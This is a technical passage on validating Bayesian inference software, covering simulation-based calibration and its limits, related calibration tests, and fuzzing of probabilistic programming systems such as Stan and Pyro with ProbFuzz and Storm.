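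**Number of draws.** More draws give finer ranks, but most plots group the ranks into bins. S draws give S + 1 possible ranks, so the bins can be equal only if their number divides S + 1. Talts and colleagues therefore recommend 1,023 draws (1,024 possible ranks) over 1,000. Their own experiments used 100 draws, which give 101 possible ranks that can't be grouped into equal bins because 101 is prime. They suggest choosing the number of bins so that the expected count is about 20 datasets per bin.

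**Thinning.** The ranks are uniformly distributed only if the draws are independent, but successive MCMC draws are correlated. If all S draws were identical, the true value would be either above or below all of them, so every rank would be 0 or S. Weaker dependence produces smaller spikes at the two ends of the rank histogram. The usual remedy is to keep only every k-th draw, where k is the number of draws divided by the effective sample size. If too few remain, the tester runs the chain for longer. Talts and colleagues found that thinning this way removed the spikes, although some dependence remains, and that stricter rules brought no significant benefit.

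A parameter that takes only a few values will often tie with some of the engine's draws. Suppose it is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the data carry no information about it. When the true value is 0, no draw can be smaller, so the rank is 0. This happens half the time, even though the engine is correct. Modrák and colleagues solve this by picking the rank at random from the tied positions. Their rule also covers continuous quantities that get rounded to exactly zero.

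**The prior.** The tester has to be able to draw from the prior, which rules out improper priors (those that don't add up to 1). Very wide priors are allowed but can generate absurd data. Suppose an evaluator gives the log-odds of a failure rate a normal prior with standard deviation 10, thinking of it as uninformative. About 65% of the simulated AI systems would then fail less than 1% or more than 99% of the time. Most of the test datasets would be unlike any the evaluator expects, and the engine might fail on them for reasons that don't matter in practice. One remedy is to choose a prior that generates plausible data. When real data are available, ArviZ's *Simulation-based calibration checking* recommends the variant developed in *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025), which draws the true values from the posterior instead.

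### What correct and faulty ranks look like

Suppose the engine for the normal model centres its draws correctly but makes their standard deviation 10% too small. A 90% interval should extend 1.645 posterior standard deviations to each side of the mean, but this engine's intervals extend only 0.9 × 1.645 = 1.48. A normal distribution has 86% of its probability within that distance of its mean, so 86% of the nominal 90% intervals contain the true parameter value.

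With 99 draws from each fit, the true value has 100 possible ranks. If these are divided into ten equal groups, a correct engine run on 1,000 datasets gives about 100 results in each group. The faulty engine gives about 124, 100, 94, 91 and 90 in the lower five groups, and the same numbers in reverse in the upper five. The true value falls outside the draws, or near their edge, more often than it should. The table compares this fault with two others.

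| Engine | Ranks 0–9 | Ranks 40–59 | Ranks 90–99 | Coverage of 90% intervals | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 200 | 100 | 90% | Flat |
| Standard deviation 10% too small | 124 | 181 | 124 | 86% | U-shaped |
| Standard deviation 10% too large | 80 | 219 | 80 | 93% | Humped |
| Mean too high by 0.2 standard deviations | 139 | 196 | 70 | 89% | Sloping down to the right |

The last row shows why ranks are more useful than coverage alone. Intervals that are too high miss more true values below them but fewer above them, so coverage drops by less than a percentage point. But the lowest ranks are twice as common as the highest. When the engine's draws are too high, low ranks become more common because fewer draws lie below the true value.

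With 1,000 datasets, a correct engine's count in any one bin would vary by chance, falling between about 76 and 125 in 99% of runs. The faulty engine's expected count of 124 is just inside that range, so the test could miss the fault. With 10,000 datasets, the range would be about 920 to 1,080, and the faulty engine's expected count of 1,237 would be far outside it.

The ranks show a slope for the usual version of "eight schools" because the sampler struggles to enter the narrow part of the funnel, where τ, the parameter for the variation between schools, is small. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, ran SBC on this version with 500 datasets, keeping 150 of 3,000 draws from each fit. The ranks of τ were skewed towards small values because the chains missed the region where τ is small, which made their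 draws too high. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, ranked the model's overall mean rather than τ. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo passed on the equivalent version without a funnel, while variational inference failed on the original version.

### Plots without bins, and formal tests

A histogram depends on how the tester groups the ranks into bins. Säilynoja and colleagues plot one sample of 250 values twice. With 20 bins, every bar stays inside its 95% range, but with 50 bins, some bars fall outside. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of bars. With 20 bars and 99% ranges, a correct engine has roughly an 18% chance of at least one bar falling outside its range.

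The cumulative distribution avoids both problems. For each possible rank, the tester plots the share of datasets with that rank or a lower one. A correct engine gives a line close to the diagonal. For such an engine, the number of datasets at or below a given rank follows a binomial distribution, which gives a range for that point. Säilynoja and colleagues widen these ranges together until 95% of curves from a correct engine would stay inside them at every point. A curve that leaves these simultaneous bands at any point fails the test at the 5% level.

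With many datasets, the bands lie close to the diagonal, so it helps to subtract the diagonal and plot only the difference. The resulting shapes differ from those in the histogram. Intervals that are too narrow, which give a U in the histogram, make the difference plot rise at first, fall through zero in the middle and climb back to zero at the end. Draws that are too low give a U in the difference plot.

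The difference plot can show faults that the histogram doesn't show. Talts and colleagues tested INLA, a fast approximation that doesn't use MCMC, on a map of HIV prevalence in Kenya. Every histogram bar was inside its range, but the difference plot showed slightly too many low ranks. They still judged the approximation good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%. They considered it inappropriate for a country like Australia, where prevalence was 0.1%, because most survey counts would be zero.

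A formal test reduces the ranks to a single p-value, which is convenient when a model has hundreds of parameters. Talts and colleagues found that a chi-square test on the bins did not work particularly well. It treats every pattern of uneven bars alike, although real faults mostly produce slopes, U-shapes and humps. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak at detecting deviations at the extreme ranks, where overly narrow intervals show up most clearly. In simulations with 100 values, the simultaneous bands did about as well as the best specialised tests, but were less likely to detect some samples concentrated in the middle. Modrák and colleagues generally prefer plots to p-values because a plot also shows what kind of error to look for.

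SBC uses two versions of the same model, one that simulates data and one that the engine fits. A failure doesn't show whether the mistake is in the simulator, the fitted program, or the engine. In one of Talts and colleagues' experiments, the simulator drew a regression coefficient from a prior with standard deviation 10, while the fitted program assumed 1. The histogram was U-shaped even though the engine fitted the program correctly. Testers usually trust two of the three components and use SBC to check the third.

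### From quantiles to ranks

The method goes back to Cook, Gelman and Rubin's *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* (2006). They simulated true values and data in the same way, but recorded the share of the engine's draws that fell below the true value. They then converted each share to the matching point of a standard normal distribution, squared the results, and summed them across datasets. For a correct engine, the total should follow a chi-square distribution.

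They tested it on a model with six groups of observations, using 20 datasets and 5,000 draws from each fit. The correct code passed. When they made the code use the total number of observations instead of each group's own number, the statistics for every parameter were extreme. A second planted mistake, a prior variance of 5 instead of 25, mainly affected the overall mean and a ratio computed from it, and this pattern pointed to the right part of the code.

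The flaw was in the mathematics for finite runs. Cook and colleagues had proved that the shares become uniform as the number of draws grows without limit, even if the draws are dependent. With finitely many draws, a share can be exactly 0 or 1, and the matching point of the normal distribution is then infinite. With 100 independent draws, this happens in about 2% of datasets, and a single case makes the total infinite. Dependent draws make such cases more common.

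The problem caused false alarms for users. Daniel Simpson, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, recalls in the blog post *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018) that the team wanted to compare models in Stan and in BUGS, an older system, but kept getting bad results even for models they knew worked. In the Stan forum thread *Cook et al spike at 0*, someone posted two unlabelled histograms, one of quantiles from 100,000 replications and the other of numbers drawn from a uniform distribution. Another participant found them "a little bit too easy to differentiate".

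In a 2017 correction, Gelman acknowledged the effect of dependent draws. The following year, Talts and colleagues replaced the shares with ranks, which are exactly uniform for any number of independent draws, and added thinning. On a linear regression that Stan is known to fit accurately, the 2006 procedure showed strong deviations, while the new one showed none. The *Simulation-Based Calibration* chapter of Stan's user guide now describes the 2018 version. Modrák and colleagues later added the rule for ties and renamed the method "simulation-based calibration checking" because it measures calibration without improving it.

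Cai and colleagues also use the results to correct the intervals. In the normal model above, they deliberately made the posterior standard deviation three times too small. Using only the simulations, they estimated that the draws needed stretching by a factor of 3.08, and the stretched 90% intervals covered the true value 90.9% of the time.

### What a run costs

SBC multiplies the computing time of an analysis by the number of datasets, since each one needs its own fit. If a fit takes a minute, 1,000 of them take about 17 hours on one processor. The fits don't depend on each other, so 100 processors can finish them in ten minutes. All of Talts and colleagues' examples took at most a few hours on computing clusters. But if a single fit takes ten hours, 1,000 fits take more than four days even on 100 processors. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) calls the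 computational burden "immense" for one approximation method, even with fast simulators, and infeasible for large models that simulate an economy agent by agent.

Taking fewer draws saves only some of the computing time, because an adaptive sampler such as Stan's has to warm up again for every dataset. Running quicker checks first is a better way to save time. Simpson reports that when the team tried SBC on samplers they knew to be broken, the draws were so dependent that thinning them to 100 was impractical. Ordinary convergence diagnostics would already have ruled out these samplers. A small SBC run is also worthwhile, since 20 datasets were enough for Cook and colleagues to expose gross errors.

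Simulation-based calibration is faster to run on amortised inference, because a trained network needs no new fit for each dataset. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) trained one network for each of several benchmark tasks, using 30,000 simulations per task, then checked each network on 1,000 new datasets with 399 posterior draws per dataset. Most of the networks were well calibrated, but one was clearly overconfident on a task where the useful data are mixed with irrelevant numbers. The check matters more for amortised inference than for MCMC, because a trained network lacks MCMC's guarantee of converging to the correct posterior in the long run.

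### A pass in a study of AI decisions

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used SBC to validate a model of how closely a decision-maker's choices follow expected utility, which weighs each outcome's value by its probability. The model has one parameter for this sensitivity and others for the decision-maker's beliefs and values. Helzner fitted the model in Stan to 999 simulated datasets, with 1,998 warmup and 3,996 sampling iterations each, and kept every fourth draw. Checking one version of the model therefore took about six million iterations. The ranks were consistent with uniformity for all parameters.

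Helzner states two limits of this result. The test checked each parameter separately, so it could have missed an error in how the parameters vary together. It also could not show whether the data were informative, because a wide posterior can be perfectly calibrated. In this model, different combinations of beliefs and values lead to almost the same choices, so the posteriors for beliefs and values stay wide even when the software works correctly. A separate test of how well the model recovers known parameters was needed to show that the sensitivity can be estimated well from choices, but the beliefs and values only poorly.

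The choice of prior further limits what the SBC result shows. The SBC runs drew 90% of their sensitivity values from between 0.19 and 5.18. When Helzner applied the model to insurance-claim choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prior put 90% of its probability between 5.5 and 67, and the model had 32 features per option instead of 5. Helzner checked this larger version with 20 parameter-recovery runs for each combination of AI model and task. The SBC result is evidence that the code and sampler work, but it gives little information about calibration in the range where the AI systems' sensitivities were expected to lie.

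## What simulation-based calibration misses

An inference engine that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior still produces uniform ranks for every parameter. SBC takes the true value from the prior too, so the true value and the draws have the same distribution, and every rank is equally likely. Modrák and colleagues mention that this can happen in practice through indexing bugs, which leave some of the data unused, and approximate methods that stay at the prior. With a uniform prior on a failure rate, someone would soon notice that every AI system gets a 90% interval from 5% to 95%, but with an informative prior the intervals would look reasonable.

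### A test quantity that uses the data

Take the normal model again, where θ has the prior N(0, 1) and y is θ plus noise of variance 1. The squared distance between data and parameter, (y − θ)², exposes the fault:

- For the true value, y − θ is just the noise, so the squared distance averages 1.
- Draws from the correct posterior have the same distribution as the true value, so they also average 1.
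- A draw from the prior is independent of y. Their variances, 1 and 2, add up, so the squared distance averages 3.

About 70% of the faulty engine's draws lie further from the data than the true value does, when only half should. If the tester ranks the true value's squared distance from the data among those of 99 draws, its average rank is about 30 instead of 49.5. Twenty datasets are enough to detect this difference at three standard errors.

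The fault doesn't show in the ranks of θ because the errors cancel. On average, the true value exceeds two-thirds of the draws when y is positive and one-third when y is negative. Testers had almost always ranked the parameters alone, and several papers concluded that SBC could never detect an engine that returns the prior. Modrák and colleagues showed that it can if the test quantity depends on the data.

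Simulation-based calibration (SBC) can miss a program that ignores part of the data. A program that reads only the first 50 of 100 trials computes the correct posterior given those 50, so it passes SBC for every test quantity that doesn't involve the other 50.

### Why the likelihood is a good default

In the normal model, the log-likelihood is −(y − θ)²/2 plus a constant, so ranking by it reverses the ranking by squared distance. Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking each parameter, the likelihood of all the data, and a few quantities that matter to the particular analysis.

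Their theoretical argument uses a different quantity, the correct posterior density divided by the engine's. True values fall where this ratio is high more often than the engine's draws do. The difference has the same direction in every dataset, so it adds up instead of cancelling. They prove that an engine passes SBC for this ratio only if its posterior is correct, so SBC can in principle detect any error.

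The ratio of the correct posterior to the engine's output suggests which quantities to test, although a tester who could compute it would already have the correct posterior and wouldn't need SBC. If the engine returns the prior instead of the posterior, the ratio is posterior ÷ prior, which equals likelihood ÷ marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is constant for a given dataset, so the likelihood is the ideal test quantity for this fault. If the engine uses the wrong prior, the likelihood cancels out of the ratio and may be a poor choice.

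Modrák and colleagues give an example of the second kind, adapted from a discussion on Stan's forum. The task was to represent an increasing list of positive numbers that add up to 1. One of three proposed versions had an off-by-one error in the exponent of its Jacobian. Ranking the smallest number on the list revealed the error within 400 datasets, while ranking the likelihood took far more. The smallest number revealed the error sooner because it equals the missing factor, which makes it the ideal ratio, up to a constant for each dataset.

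They also tested deliberately wrong posteriors for a model with two unknown means and three observations (20 in one case):

| Fault | Each mean separately | Likelihood of all the data | Other quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the prior | Passes | Fails after a handful of datasets | Likelihoods of single observations also fail |
| Ignores 1 of 3 observations | Passes | Fails after about 20 datasets | Likelihood of the ignored observation shows a larger discrepancy |
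| Ignores 1 of 20 observations | Passes | Small discrepancy even after 1,000 datasets | Likelihood of the ignored observation fails fairly quickly |
| Omits the correlation between the means | Passes | Fails first | Sum, difference and product also fail |
| Errors cancel across datasets | Passes | Fails only with many datasets | Absolute value of a mean fails quickly |
| Small random bias in each mean | Fails eventually | Fails sooner | Difference also fails sooner |

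The likelihood was useful in every row, though not always the most sensitive. The third row matters most for large datasets. Dropping one observation in 20 barely changes the posterior, so a tester would have to suspect that observation to find the bug quickly.

In the blog post *Simulation-based calibration checking (SBC) is stronger than you thought!*, Modrák says that detecting every possible problem may in theory require checking infinitely many quantities. Each added quantity also brings another chance of a false alarm. A reply under the post calls this fear overblown, because the quantities tend to fail together and a false alarm disappears with more simulations. A false alarm is also less harmful than a missed bug, since it only means checking correct code again.

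### Joint errors and errors that cancel

The engine in the fourth row draws each mean from its correct distribution but treats the two as independent, although their posterior correlation is 0.8, so any result that combines them is wrong. Intervals for the sum are a quarter too narrow, and a nominal 90% interval contains the true value only 78% of the time. Intervals for the difference are more than twice as wide as they should be. An analyst who adds or multiplies several uncertain quantities, as risk models do, should therefore rank the final result as well as each quantity that goes into it.

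For the fifth row, Modrák and colleagues constructed a posterior that gives too many low ranks when the data average is positive and too many high ranks when it is negative. They prove that whenever the ranks of a test quantity are uniform overall but its posterior is wrong, the ranks are uneven within some group of datasets. A tester could check each group separately, but each test would use fewer datasets. Reversing the sign of the parameter in one group is more efficient, because the errors then add up and all the datasets contribute to one test.

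This gap is probably less serious than the others. Modrák and colleagues had to design the posterior carefully, and they could not find a plausible bug that a quantity like the absolute value detected best.

### Mistakes shared by the simulator and the model

If the simulator and the fitted program contain the same mistake, simulation-based calibration will not reveal it, whatever the test quantity or number of datasets. A tester who generates the simulator automatically from the model code saves work but copies every mistake in that code into the simulator.

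SBC will also pass if the shared mistake is a false assumption about the world, such as that the 100 trials are independent. Likewise, Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026) note in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* that a neural network can approximate its simulator's posterior accurately and still be wrong for real observations. Finding such errors requires checks that use real data.

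Gravitational-wave astronomy provides an example of an error that this kind of test could easily miss. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), which describes the methods behind a catalogue of detections, reports that analysts had used the wrong prior for the calibration of the two LIGO detectors. They had set it from a ratio instead of the reciprocal, which for small calibration errors amounts to giving the prior mean the wrong sign. A simulation that drew its calibration errors from the same prior would have matched the analysis. The analysts found the mistake when they inferred one detector's calibration directly from a real signal. Reanalysis mostly changed the posteriors by no more than sampling error, although the estimated sky position of GW150914, the first detected signal, shifted visibly.

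### Errors too small for the number of datasets

Simulated tests missed another error in the same field, but not because of a shared mistake. Analysts take a few seconds of detector data around a signal and use a window function to fade the ends to zero. This removes part of the noise power, leaving a fraction β. Five inference codes tried to compensate by dividing a term in the log-likelihood by β.

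Talbot, Biscoveanu and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference with finite time series II* that this correction was wrong. The signal lies in the middle of the segment, where the window leaves the noise unchanged, so dividing by β counted the data 1/β times and made the posteriors too narrow. The pasted line in the failure-rate program caused a similar error by counting each trial twice. Comparing the five codes with each other would not have revealed the error, because they all had the same factor.

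The simulated data did not contain the mistake, so a large enough test could reveal it. Talbot and colleagues simulated 5,000 signals with a strong window (β = 0.69) and a single unknown, the distance to the source. They used a probability–probability test, which is closely related to SBC and checks whether intervals of every level contain the true value as often as they should. The code failed with the factor and passed without it, but the p-value became reliably small only after hundreds of signals. Developers usually simulate fewer because each analysis takes so much computing. Earlier tests of several inference codes had used too few signals to reveal the mistake.

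The required number of datasets is easy to estimate for a simple coverage test. With N datasets, the measured coverage of a correct 90% interval has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/N), or 0.3/√N. To detect a shortfall g at three standard errors, the tester needs

N = (0.9/g)²

For normal posteriors with the right mean, this gives:

| Variance understated by | Actual coverage of 90% intervals | Datasets needed |
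|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.1% | about 10,000 |
| 12.5% | 87.6% | about 1,400 |
| 19% | 86.1% | about 540 |
| 31% | 82.7% | about 150 |

The last row approximates Talbot and colleagues' simulated test. The second row approximates the worst cases in the detectors' first three observing runs, where the windows were gentler. Both rows assume that the data largely determine the posterior. The fault visibly affected later results. *GWTC-4.0* (2026) reports that correcting it in one test of general relativity increased the posterior standard deviations by 7%. The correction also lowered the Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour a signal over pure noise, by 21%.

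With 10,000 datasets, SBC has only about a 50% chance of detecting a 5% error, and at one minute per fit, those datasets take a week on one processor. A test against a known posterior needs a similar number of draws, 7,200, but can get them all from one long run, whereas each SBC fit contributes only one true value. Taking more draws per fit does little to help. Modrák and colleagues suggest that, unless a tester can run many thousands of datasets, it is hardly worth taking more draws than the convergence checks require, which is at least 100 effective draws.

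A better test quantity can reduce the number of datasets needed when the same fault affects many parameters. In the window error, for example, the faulty codes raised the likelihood to a power, so the likelihood is the ideal quantity for detecting it. In an idealised normal posterior with 15 parameters, all well determined by the data, ranking the likelihood would reveal the 12.5% error with fewer than 100 datasets, compared with 1,400 for the coverage of any single parameter.

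### Measuring how wrong an approximation is

A posterior variance that is 5% too small would probably pass SBC with 200 datasets and almost certainly fail with 50,000, but the posterior is equally useful in both cases. Gelman raises this problem in the blog post *Simulation-based calibration: Some challenges and directions for future research*. SBC tests whether the computation is exactly right, but even NUTS is only approximate, and nobody expects variational inference to have perfect coverage. Gelman would prefer to measure how large the miscalibration is, much as people use R-hat without expecting it to equal exactly 1.

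Gelman tentatively suggests one measure, the posterior mean minus the true value, divided by the posterior standard deviation. For a correct normal posterior, this has variance 1 across datasets. A variance of 4 would mean that the reported standard deviations are half as large as they should be. Gelman also points out that severe problems often show up in a single simulated dataset, especially if the model has many groups. For example, a model with a separate failure rate for each of 50 tasks provides 50 true values at once.

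*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) presents TARP, a test from simulation-based inference that checks the coverage of all the parameters together. For each simulated dataset, TARP picks a random reference point, centers a ball on it that just reaches the true value, and records the fraction of the engine's draws inside the ball. For a correct engine, these fractions are uniformly distributed. The test needs only draws, so it works with many unknowns. In a simulated astronomy problem with 256 unknown pixel values, 500 datasets were enough to distinguish an exact sampler from a subtly biased one.

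TARP is equivalent to ranking the distance from the reference point, so it can miss the same errors as SBC. Lemos and colleagues prove that a posterior is correct if its coverage is right for every way of choosing reference points, including choices that depend on the data. When they chose the points without looking at the data, an engine that returned the prior passed. It failed when they placed the points near the first observation. In the normal model above, placing the point exactly at y gives the squared-distance test. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) uses TARP to measure the size of the miscalibration, reporting the average gap between measured and nominal coverage over all levels.

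Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, instead train a classifier to tell true values from the engine's draws. The classifier takes a parameter value and the dataset, and estimates the probability that the value is the true one. If the engine is correct, no classifier can do better than guessing. If the engine returns the prior, a classifier can use the data to tell the two apart. In the normal model with y = 2, and with true values and draws weighted equally, the best classifier would assign a 70% probability of being the true value to θ = 1, but only 4% to θ = −1. These probabilities depend on the ratio of the correct posterior density to the engine's, so the classifier in effect learns the ideal test quantity that Modrák and colleagues identified.

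The classifier's accuracy on new examples gives a valid p-value and a lower bound on the divergence between the two posteriors. In a 16-dimensional normal model, this test was more powerful than SBC, and sometimes matched SBC run on ten times as many datasets. But the comparison favoured the classifier, which had access to the engine's exact density. SBC used a separate chi-square test on each parameter, with a correction for multiple tests, and did not use the likelihood.

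Yao and Domke also compared neural approximations for a 14-parameter model of how galaxies cluster. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap), the best single network had a divergence of 0.068 on the largest version of the data, and a combination of five networks had 0.035. Shifting a one-dimensional normal posterior by half its standard deviation gives about 0.03. Both approximations were detectably wrong, but the combination was clearly better, and two failed tests would not have shown that difference. Because the estimated divergence is a lower bound, a value near zero may only mean that the classifier is weak. In the galaxy example, also giving the classifier the networks' own densities greatly improved its predictions and tightened the bound.

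## Fuzzing probabilistic programming systems

The tests described so far use hand-picked models, but an inference engine may fail only on a combination of distributions, data and settings that nobody has tried. Fuzzing can find such combinations. A program called a fuzzer generates thousands of inputs, runs the software on each, and reports the ones that make it fail. For a probabilistic programming system, each input consists of a model, data to fit it to, and settings for the inference engine.

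Crashes are easy to detect because valid input should never cause one, whatever the model. Wrong numbers are harder to detect because the run still ends normally. To find them, a fuzzer needs some way to check the posterior of a model it has just generated.

### 118 past bugs

In *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018) made the first systematic study of bugs in these systems and built ProbFuzz, a fuzzer for them. They searched the change histories of Stan, Pyro and Edward (a Python system that ran on Google's TensorFlow library) and found 1,837 changes whose descriptions contained words such as "bug", "nan" or "overflow". Of these, 455 fixed code, and 118 of those fixed bugs specific to probabilistic inference.

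| Type of bug | Usual symptom | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension or boundary value | Crash, or an undefined value in the output | 38 | 32% |
| Algorithm or accuracy | Plausible but inaccurate results | 35 | 30% |
| Language or translation | Failed build, runtime error or wrong result | 26 | 22% |
| General numerical | Inaccurate or undefined value | 19 | 16% |

The accuracy bugs, which were silent, included code that counted some variables twice, formulas with missing terms, and a function that filled a whole array from the first element of a list. Some bugs of other types were also silent, such as a translation bug that made repeated runs of the same program give widely different results. The true share of silent bugs is probably higher than these figures suggest, because the study could only count bugs that somebody had noticed and fixed.

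Most of the bug reports contained a short program, so a fuzzer for these systems doesn't need to generate long ones. Reproducing a bug usually also required suitable data.

### From a template to a program

A ProbFuzz user writes a template, which is a model with holes in it. The fuzzer fills the holes. Here, in simplified notation, is a template for a straight line through the origin, with one of the programs that ProbFuzz generated:

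```
Template                    Generated program
x = a list of numbers       x = 1, 2, ...
y = c * x                   y = 7, 14, ...
w ~ ??                      w ~ gamma(97.5, 86.2)
p ~ ??                      p ~ beta(44, 44)
y ~ ??(w * x, p)            y ~ normal(w * x, p)
```

ProbFuzz starts with the last line. It randomly picks a distribution with two parameters, here the normal. The second parameter of a normal distribution is its standard deviation, which must be positive, so the prior for p has to be a distribution that gives only positive values, such as a beta but not a normal. The fuzzer then picks parameter values for the priors, either at random within the legal range or close to its edge. Some edge values are deliberately illegal, to test whether the system rejects them. Finally, it generates the data, here using a slope of 7.

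A fuzzer that ignored these rules about distributions produced programs that mostly failed immediately. Only 6% of its Stan programs ran to a usable result, compared with 89% when the rules were followed.

A separate translator for each system turns the generated program into Stan code or into Python code for Edward or Pyro. ProbFuzz runs all the versions and checks for crashes, undefined values and unusually slow runs. It then compares the posterior means. For two means a and b, the score is

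|a − b| ÷ (|a| + |b|)

and for several parameters ProbFuzz takes the average. The score runs from 0 to 1, and Dutta and colleagues inspected programs that scored above 0.1. For a single positive parameter, this means that one system's estimate is at least 22% larger than the other's.

This check can miss real faults. In the failure-rate example, the missing Jacobian scores 0.13, just large enough to report, but the pasted likelihood line scores 0.06 and would pass. Stan's 2016 sampler fault, which left the means correct, would score about zero however many programs the fuzzer ran. The check can also raise false alarms. If the true mean is 0 and two correct engines return 0.01 and −0.01, the score is 1, the maximum.

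### Two answers from four systems

For the program above, Edward, Pyro and BUGS (Stan's predecessor) estimated w to be close to 7, while Stan estimated it to be close to 1. The score for estimates of 7 and 1 is 0.75, so ProbFuzz would report the program.

A majority of systems can be wrong, so a developer still has to work out which answer is correct. The data fit a slope of 7 perfectly and the noise p cannot exceed 1, so the posterior mean can be close to 7 even though the prior for w, with a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 0.11, makes 7 very unlikely. If x runs from 1 to 10, the exact posterior mean is about 6.96. Stan's answer, which was close to the prior mean, was therefore wrong.

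The cause could still have been a bug, or a run that was too short. There are several ways to tell them apart:

- Run the engine for longer, which reduces random error but not the error from a bug. A chain that is stuck may not improve either, so a gap that persists doesn't prove there is a bug.
- Start the chains near the answer that the other systems gave. A correct but slow sampler should stay there, whereas one with the wrong target will drift away.
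- Change one part of the program at a time and see whether the error remains.
- Repeat the run with different random seeds, to rule out chance. Dutta (2023), in *Randomness-Aware Testing of Machine Learning-Based Systems*, identified 461 tests in 114 machine-learning libraries that fail if the developer doesn't fix the seed, and warns that fixed seeds can hide bugs.

Dutta and colleagues found that the error remained whatever parameters they gave the beta prior. Stan had also printed warnings that a value passed to the beta density was negative. The translated program declared p as a real number without limits, so the sampler could try values outside the range from 0 to 1, where the beta density is undefined. When they declared those limits, Stan returned 7.

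Longer runs would therefore not fix the problem, but the sampler's code wasn't at fault either. Stan users must declare the limits, and the generated program broke this rule. Dutta and colleagues still consider this a weakness of Stan, because a user who doesn't know the right answer may ignore the warnings. Stan's developers often advise changing the model when inference fails, which helps only if the user notices the failure.

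### Three substitutes for a known answer

Comparing systems is the broadest check because it covers the language, compiler and engine together. It can miss mistakes that the systems share, as with the five gravitational-wave codes, and two systems that use the same numerical library may share its bugs. For small programs, ProbFuzz can avoid this problem by comparing results with those of PSI, a solver that computes exact posteriors algebraically.

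Developers can also compare two algorithms within one system, such as NUTS and variational inference in Stan. The model isn't translated, so a translation error can't cause a disagreement. But both algorithms use the same compiled density, so a missing Jacobian would affect both. They may also disagree when neither has a bug, because variational inference often gives intervals that are too narrow. Comparing two versions of the same algorithm avoids the second problem and helps find recently introduced faults.

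A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change when the input changes. It can be tested without knowing the correct output for either input. For example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x), whatever the value. The failure-rate program with 3 failures in 100 trials has several such relations:

| Change to the program | Correct effect on the mean | A fault that breaks the relation |
|---|---|---|
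| Reorder the trials | None | If the program reads only the first 50 trials, the mean is 7.7% when all the failures come early and 1.9% when they all come late |
| Swap failures and successes | 3.9% becomes 96.1% | If the likelihood uses −θ in place of log(1 − θ), 4.1% becomes 99.0% instead of 95.9% |
| Use the log-odds as the parameter, with the matching prior | None | If the compiler omits the Jacobian for limited parameters, the original gives 3.0% and the new version 3.9% |

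The test in the first row catches a fault that simulation-based calibration misses unless the test quantity involves the ignored trials. The test in the second row catches a fault that is nearly invisible when failures are rare. When the engine uses sampling, both sides of each comparison are random, so each test needs a tolerance.

A faulty engine can still satisfy all three relations. One that counts every trial twice gives 3.5% in any order, 96.5% after the swap and 3.5% with log-odds. The relations also have to be true of the model. Reordering the observations should not change the posterior if they are independent, but it should in a time-series model. Dutta and colleagues say that metamorphic relations are hard to design, and ProbFuzz relies on comparisons instead.

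### What ProbFuzz found

ProbFuzz generated 1,000 programs from each of four templates for each system and found 67 new bugs: 54 dimension or boundary bugs, 5 translation bugs, 3 numerical bugs and 5 potential accuracy bugs. Only about 7% of the new bugs were of the silent type, compared with 30% of the past ones. By publication, developers had accepted 51 of the new bugs, rejected 8 and already fixed 1, and they had not yet decided on the other 7.

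Dutta and colleagues counted each place in the code that they corrected as a separate bug, so 30 of the accepted bugs come from a single set of changes to PyTorch, the library Pyro is built on. Many PyTorch distributions did not check that their parameters were in range. Pyro's developers asked for the checks to be added to PyTorch, where they would also benefit other users.

Large disagreements were common, which made the accuracy bugs hard to isolate. On the linear regression template, about 14% of Edward's programs had a disagreement score above 0.8 against the reference solution, compared with less than 10% for Pyro and Stan. A score above 0.8 means that one mean is more than nine times the other or has the opposite sign. People had to inspect a sample of these cases by hand, and most such disagreements can come from poor convergence or an awkward model.

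ProbFuzz also rediscovered ten old bugs, covering eight of the nine combinations of system and bug type that the researchers tried. The exception was accuracy bugs in Stan. ProbFuzz's templates described only simple models, without the hierarchical structure that many analysts use, and the researchers say it is unsuited to bugs that require precise analysis.

The results describe software from 2018, so the counts indicate the kinds of bugs that occur but not how many remain in current versions. Edward2 has since replaced Edward, which is no longer developed. Pyro now has a related system, NumPyro, which runs on a different numerical library, JAX. Stan is still in use, and its developers scheduled a full-day tutorial for June 2026, according to a notice on the blog page *Stein's method, learning and inference*. Another notice, on the page *7 1/2 Schools*, introduces a new sampler that accepts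 models written in Stan, PyMC or NumPyro.

### Shrinking a failing program

A ten-line Stan program can run more than 6,000 lines of Stan's own code, so a developer has a lot of code to search even when the failing program is short. *Storm* (Dutta, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shrinks failing programs automatically. It makes one simplification, runs the program again, and keeps the change if the same failure occurs. It repeats this until no further simplification preserves the failure.

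Some of Storm's simplifications, such as deleting a loop, would suit any programming language, while others depend on knowledge of probability. Storm can replace Normal(52.15, 10.2) with Normal(0, 1), fix an unknown at a constant that its prior allows, or remove half the data while keeping paired lists the same length. It also keeps halving the number of iterations as long as the failure persists.

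The researchers tried Storm on 47 failing programs, 34 in Stan and 13 in Pyro. For Stan, the reduced programs had on average 49% less code, 67% less data and 96% fewer iterations. For Pyro, the reductions were 58%, 96% and 99%.

One of the Stan programs modelled which topics people write about, using 36 lines of code and about 4 kilobytes of data. After 70 iterations of variational inference, it returned undefined values. Storm cut it to 11 lines and 41 bytes of data, leaving only a single draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of proportions that add up to 1. This narrowed the likely cause to how the engine handled that distribution. The fault was in how the engine adapted its step size.

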